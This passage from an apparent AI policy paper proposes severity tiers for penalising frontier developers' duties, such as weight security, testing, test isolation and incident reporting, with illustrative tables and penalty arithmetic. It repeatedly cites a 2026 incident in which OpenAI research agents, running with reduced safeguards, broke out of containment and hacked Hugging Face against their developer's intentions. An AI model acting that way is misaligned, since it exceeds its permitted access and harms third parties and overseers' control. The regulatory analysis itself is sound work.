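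The incident is a good reason to move isolation from Medium to High, mainly because OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards. Such tests will often reduce safeguards, since a developer cannot measure what a model can do if it keeps refusing. Isolation then has to make up for the missing safeguards, which the first pass was wrong to count on. The intrusion itself is weaker evidence. Like the blackouts FERC cited, it shows that the route exists but not how often a leak leads to harm, and it fell far short of a catastrophe as California defines the term.

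The duty to apply safeguards before release would not have helped, because OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model it used only internally. A regulator that ties every safeguard to release will miss this kind of failure.

Another gap in the list is that none of the eight duties requires a developer to train a model to respect limits. Testing comes closest, if it covers how a model behaves as well as what it can do. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models acted against their developer's intentions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists changes to training and alignment auditing among the fixes, along with tighter network protections and a more centralised incident response.

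The incident supports the Medium tier for evaluators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in May. METR says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

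A full inquiry would need much more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models themselves and search the training data. Narrow access limited what outsiders could learn but did not cause the intrusion. The list also supports a Medium tier for transcripts, since investigators with every other kind of access would still struggle without them.

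The dates show why reporting needs two parts, an early notice and a fuller report later. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, eight days after the end of the period the investigators examined. On 29 July it was still working with outside advisers to confirm what the models had done and how other companies were affected. It published its full report on 26 August. The dates alone do not show that OpenAI was late, because a deadline would normally run from the day it learned that its models were responsible. But if the law required only one report, it would come either too late for the people affected or too early to explain much.

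### Like tiers for like duties

The sixth step, comparing similar duties, changes the result for safety frameworks. The thresholds in a framework work like the planner's method for setting limits on the grid. If a developer sets a threshold too high, a dangerous model passes every test and gets no extra protection, just as if the developer had not tested it. Setting thresholds therefore belongs in the High tier with testing.

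Developers set different thresholds for requiring safeguards. Ayobami observes that Meta's framework at the time required them only once a model had every capability an attack would need, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. The same model could therefore be considered safe to release under one framework and too dangerous under another.

Publishing the framework can stay in the Lower tier if a regulator reviews it. In California, where no official has to approve the thresholds, outside readers are the main check on them. Publication there should be in the Medium tier, like access for evaluators, because both give outsiders a chance to find what the developer missed.

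| Duty | Action | Tier | Paperwork | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Preventing theft and unauthorised copying | High | Recording security reviews | Lower |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Running tests able to find them | High | Publishing the results | Lower |
| Safeguards before release | Having them in place | High | Describing them in the release documents | Lower |
| Isolating test environments | Containing the model, and stopping the test if containment is in doubt | High | Recording who approved the test | Lower |
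| Reporting incidents | Warning people who can still limit the harm | High | Sending a full account later | Medium |
| Giving evaluators access | Letting them look closely enough to find missed dangers | Medium | Agreeing terms and dates on time | Lower |
| Safety framework | Setting thresholds and the safeguards they trigger | High | Publishing the document | Lower |
| Keeping records | Keeping transcripts of tests and agents' actions | Medium | Using the required format | Lower |

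Lying to a regulator or an evaluator does not fit into this table. The nuclear regulator judges such lies by what officials would have done had they known the truth, and that approach would work here too.

### Ranking the same duties by likelihood of violation

There are no records of how often developers break these duties when they are legally binding, but there is some evidence of how well they keep voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises made in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

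Companies scored lowest on the promise to secure model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure cannot be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds, so the average could be at most 20.8%. Companies also scored poorly on parts of testing and access. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the list, and only those two had agreements that let a US government institute examine their models.

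These scores are a poor measure of v, because a company that guards its weights perfectly but says nothing about it scores zero. Some of the 16 companies also barely develop their own models. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest.

Publication is easier to check. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies had agreed to publish a safety policy by December 2025, but only twelve policies existed, so at least eight companies (40%) had not published one.

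The next table uses invented figures for the chance that a large developer breaks a given legal duty at least once in a year, even slightly. A likelihood of 40% or more counts as High and one below 10% counts as Lower. The table lists the harm tier for the action, except for the framework, where it lists the tier for publishing.

| Duty | Tier by harm | Assumed likelihood of violation | Tier by likelihood |
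|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Medium | 60% | High |
| Securing weights | High | 50% | High |
| Publishing a safety framework | Lower | 40% | High |
| Reporting incidents | High | 40% | High |
| Isolating test environments | High | 25% | Medium |
| Giving evaluators access | Medium | 20% | Medium |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | High | 15% | Medium |
| Safeguards before release | High | 5% | Lower |

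Five duties change tier when ranked by likelihood of violation instead of severity of harm. Record-keeping moves up because a developer runs so many tests that it will almost certainly lose a transcript, usually with no consequences. Publishing frameworks moves up two tiers because developers revise them often and can easily miss the deadline for posting a change.

Isolation moves down because a developer has far fewer test environments than transcripts, and a leak from a test environment would put its own network at risk. Testing moves down because developers also have commercial reasons to learn what their models can do, although pressure to release may lead them to cut the tests short. Safeguards before release fall from the top tier to the bottom because users start trying to misuse a popular model as soon as it comes out. A developer that released one without safeguards would be found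 out almost at once, so few would try it.

Fines based on likelihood of violation would punish a late update to a document more heavily than the release of an unprotected model. Likelihood is more useful for planning inspections. Securing model weights rates High for both severity and likelihood, and nobody outside the company can see whether it has been neglected, so inspectors should probably start there. Incident reporting also rates High for both, but many violations will be late or incomplete reports rather than missing ones.

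### Too many duties in the High tier

One objection is that violating almost any duty could contribute to a catastrophe, so every duty will eventually be rated High. The objection has some force, since six of the eight actions in the illustration are High. FERC raised dozens of tiers in 2007 and lowered none, and an AI regulator would face the same pressure to raise tiers after each incident.

Splitting the eight duties into parts helps. Of the sixteen parts in the table, six are High, three are Medium and seven are Lower. These eight are the duties people worry about most. A complete law would add many notices, summaries and contact details that belong in the Lower tier.

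If the High tier still gets too crowded, a regulator could divide it by whether the damage can be undone. A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards can withdraw it the same day if it controls access to the model, but a developer that loses the weights can't undo the loss. Being able to withdraw a model lowers h, the likelihood of harm given a violation, and this difference would justify putting weight security in its own tier. The regulator could also cap the number of High duties, so that an official who wants to add one has to name another to remove. A cap is crude, but it would make officials compare duties with each other, which the word "contribute" lets them avoid.

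### No agreed model of catastrophe

Staff at a nuclear plant can calculate how much a broken pump adds to the risk of an accident, but nobody can do the same for a skipped AI test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with both the scenarios and their numbers disputed, which makes it hard to use for setting priorities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds it unclear even which hazardous events a developer should identify.

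That rules out a numerical scale like the nuclear one, but assigning a tier requires much less precision. Suppose one official thinks that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a 2% chance of leading to a $5 billion disaster, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. The first expects $100 million of harm and the second $5 million. They may disagree about whether the duty to have safeguards is High or Medium, but both will rank it far above the duty to file on time if a late filing does $10,000 of harm.

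An official can also check whether a tier depends on a particular scenario. According to METR, the most common dangers in developers' policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Someone who stole the weights could misuse the model in any of these ways, so people who disagree about which is most likely can still agree that weight security belongs in the High tier. The tier for isolation depends more on the belief that a model might act against its developer's wishes, which was easier to dismiss before July 2026.

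Someone who thinks AI catastrophes are practically impossible will reject most of the High ratings under any ranking method. But their real objection is to having these duties at all.

### Too few developers to count

Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a regulator will not have a reliable violation rate for years. If six developers went two years without breaking a duty, the true rate could still be 22% per developer per year, because at that rate there would be no violations about one time in twenty.

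The shortage of past cases is a smaller problem for v, the violation rate, because v is not part of the tier. It matters for inspections, but mainly when an agency has thousands of sites and can visit only a few. A regulator with six developers can inspect all of them every year and learn how each one behaves. It can also count smaller events, such as alarms during tests, which will be far more frequent than proven violations. The shortage is a bigger problem for h, where the regulator has to rely on reasoning about routes and barriers.

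### Penalties that discourage reporting

Putting incident reporting in the High tier could lead developers to hide incidents. Some governments deliberately separate reporting from penalties. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and Indian recommendations for the financial sector call for a "tolerant, good-faith approach", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours, which protect those who report, or with other incentives.

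The objection treats the penalty for an incident and the penalty for hiding it as one. Suppose failing to isolate a test deserves a $100 million fine and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering the failure unaided. With that fine alone, the developer expects to pay $20 million if it stays silent and $100 million if it reports, so it stays silent. The table adds a separate $100 million fine for concealment and a discount for prompt reporting.

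| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for the failure only | $100 million | $20 million |
| Added fine for concealment | $100 million | $40 million |
| Added fine and a 70% discount | $30 million | $40 million |
| Added fine and a full safe harbour | Nothing | $40 million |

As with self-reports on the grid, the concealment fine works only together with a discount. The combination improves both disclosure and deterrence, because the developer then pays $30 million for the failure instead of the $20 million it could expect to pay before. A full safe harbour secures disclosure but removes the fine for the failure, which is a serious drawback for a duty in the High tier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a compromise in which developers receive reduced penalties or immunity if they find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and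 correct it, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

A developer might also avoid learning about incidents, because it cannot report what it does not know. The reporting deadline should therefore run from when the developer knew or should have known about the incident. An alert that staff reviewed and dismissed, like the one on 27 June, is the sort of evidence that would decide whether the developer should have known. This standard gives developers a reason to investigate alarms, but it could also tempt them to install fewer, which is another reason to make monitoring part of the isolation duty.

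### Models that become more capable

A fixed tier may not suit models that keep improving. Failing to isolate a model is harmless when it can barely write a working program, but not once it can hack skillfully. Developers' own policies already adjust safeguards to a model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model at the company's second-highest level of danger needs safeguards before release, and one at the highest level needs them even during development.

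Power grid regulators dealt with a similar problem by ranking computer systems as well as duties, and the same approach could work for AI models. The tiers below are again only illustrative.

| Duty | Weak model | Dangerous model | Most dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Lower | High | High |
| Safeguards before release | Lower | High | High |
| Safeguards during development | Lower | Medium | High |
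| Isolating test environments | Lower | High | High |
| Testing and setting thresholds | High | High | High |

The bottom row is the same in every column because testing and thresholds determine which column a model belongs in. If those duties were ranked Lower for weak models, a developer could skip its tests, call a dangerous model weak, and reduce the penalty for every other violation as well.

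Someone also has to move models between columns as they improve. Ayobami suggests that regulators define each level by concrete examples of what a model can do, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, so that companies cannot argue over phrases like "significant uplift". A model that can do any listed task, or an unlisted one of equal complexity or danger, would belong at that level. The examples will quickly become outdated, but replacing an example is easier than rewriting a duty. Developers can also see before they start training which tasks would move their next model up a level.
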